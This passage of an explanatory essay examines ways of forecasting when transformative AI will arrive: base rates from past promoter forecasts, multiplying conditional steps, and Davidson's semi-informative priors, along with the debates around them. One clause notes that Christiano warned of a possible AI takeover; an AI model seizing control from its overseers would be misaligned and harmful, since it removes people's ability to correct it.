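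A simple count gives a similar answer. Suppose a reader knows of ten comparable promoter forecasts, five of which came true. Adding the failed breeder forecast lowers the success rate from 50% to 45%. With 100 earlier forecasts and 50 successes, the rate would fall only to 49.5%. These numbers are illustrative too, since nobody has compiled such a list.

Even an adjustment of five percentage points may be too large. The calculation treats the breeder as a random draw from all promoter forecasts, but people bring it up because it failed. It also treats the breeder as fully comparable to AI, despite the differences in customers, rivals and speed of learning. If the breeder counted as half a case, the rate would fall to 48%.

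### Multiplying the steps

A forecast can also fail because too many things have to go right. Suppose transformative AI by some date requires five conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The chance of meeting all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

The breeder's advocates could have listed the conditions their forecast depended on. They needed electricity demand to keep growing, uranium to become scarce, breeders to cost little more than other reactors, sodium-cooled plants to run reliably, and governments to accept plutonium as a commercial fuel. Someone who thought each of these likely should still have doubted that all five would happen. If each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all five would be 59%.

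But multiplying the probabilities of all five conditions would have made breeder dominance look less likely than it was, because success on one condition could make up for failure on another. If breeders had cost no more than light-water reactors, they could have competed even if uranium had stayed cheap. Utilities could also have paid more for breeders if uranium had become very expensive.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied the method to AI. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They gave a 60% chance of inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, and 16% of running it for less than $25 an hour. The product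 of those three is less than 4%. Other steps included building enough chips and power plants, which they put at 46%, and avoiding wars severe enough to delay AI past 2043, at 70%. The product of all ten was 0.4%.

Christiano, who later warned of a possible AI takeover within three years, wrote the most detailed criticism. He argued that many of the steps were factors that make AI easier or harder to build, so the estimate should have added up their effects. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above its average at one in 32, because each number has an even chance of being above its own. The right answer is one in two, because a high number can offset a low one. Similarly, better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AI needs. He also thought the paper neglected the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

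He objected in particular to the 16%, which was based on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. By the same reasoning, he wrote, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many visual tests.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they knew the steps were strongly correlated and had allowed for it. Their 46% for chips assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower. They also defended their doubts about physical work. They argued that many people around the world would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour but hardly anyone hires them, which suggests that robot bodies are not good enough even when a human controls them.

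Their argument about robots is better than their final estimate. If progress since 2023 had raised the probability of each of the first three steps to 95%, the total would be about 9%, because the other seven multiply to about 10%. That is more than 20 times the original figure but still low, mainly because the definition requires AI to do physical work cheaply in a world with enough chips and no major disaster. AI that transformed research and office work but left most physical jobs to people would not meet that definition, though it might well be as transformative as an industrial revolution.

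The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this kind of estimate so misleading that he recommends never using it. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he gives the example of Nate Silver, an election forecaster. In August 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination.

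Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't adjust later probabilities enough for the surprise of earlier successes, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid numbers close to 100%. The last error lets anyone make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Someone could split the five 80% conditions into ten, still give each 80%, and get 11% instead of 33% with no new information.

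Other forecasters defend the method. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Others objected that calling it a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Listing the steps is useful because it shows where people disagree, but a sceptic can abuse the method by adding steps, and a promoter can abuse it by leaving out awkward ones, such as finding buyers.

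### Priors from past research

Forecasters can also ignore what promoters say and start from how long ambitious research usually takes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not yet built AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

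The simplest version treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n)

A classic rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts with an even chance of success in the first year. After 64 years without success, it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period to 2036. But an even chance in the first year of AI research is absurd. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build, and at technologies that had transformed work. He concluded that a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable.

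| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

The estimates are higher if a trial is defined as a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a year, because both were growing fast. At the middle setting, defining a trial by research effort gives 8%, and defining it by computing power gives 15%. Davidson combined these versions, included a 10% initial chance that AGI was impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

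On this model, past failures only slightly lower the chance of future success. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, 64 years without success reduce it to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth. The failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky are therefore weak evidence that AGI is still far away, though they are a good reason to distrust the people who made them.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation, called the method "useless" because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. The objection has some merit, since the result depends largely on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by judgement. But anyone who gives a probability for AGI has made a similar choice, usually without stating it.

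The method's more serious limitation is that it deliberately leaves out most of the evidence. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, six more years without AGI would leave a 2.6% chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, regardless of what AI learned to do in those six years. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust as other evidence came in, and most of the evidence since 2021 has pointed to earlier dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* recalls that in 2023 he revised another forecaster's model, which was based on computing power, to allow for AI that improves AI. His revision moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and according to the same article, even 2043 now seems late. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the typical date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for an easier version of AGI. Many of those forecasters have no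 stake in an AI company, but they read the companies' announcements.

The starting probability can matter more than the speaker's stake. With the same illustrative inputs as before, someone who starts at Davidson's 8% and hears a promoter say "soon" ends at 11%. Hearing it from a neutral expert would raise the figure to 26%, still below the 30% starting point in the earlier example.
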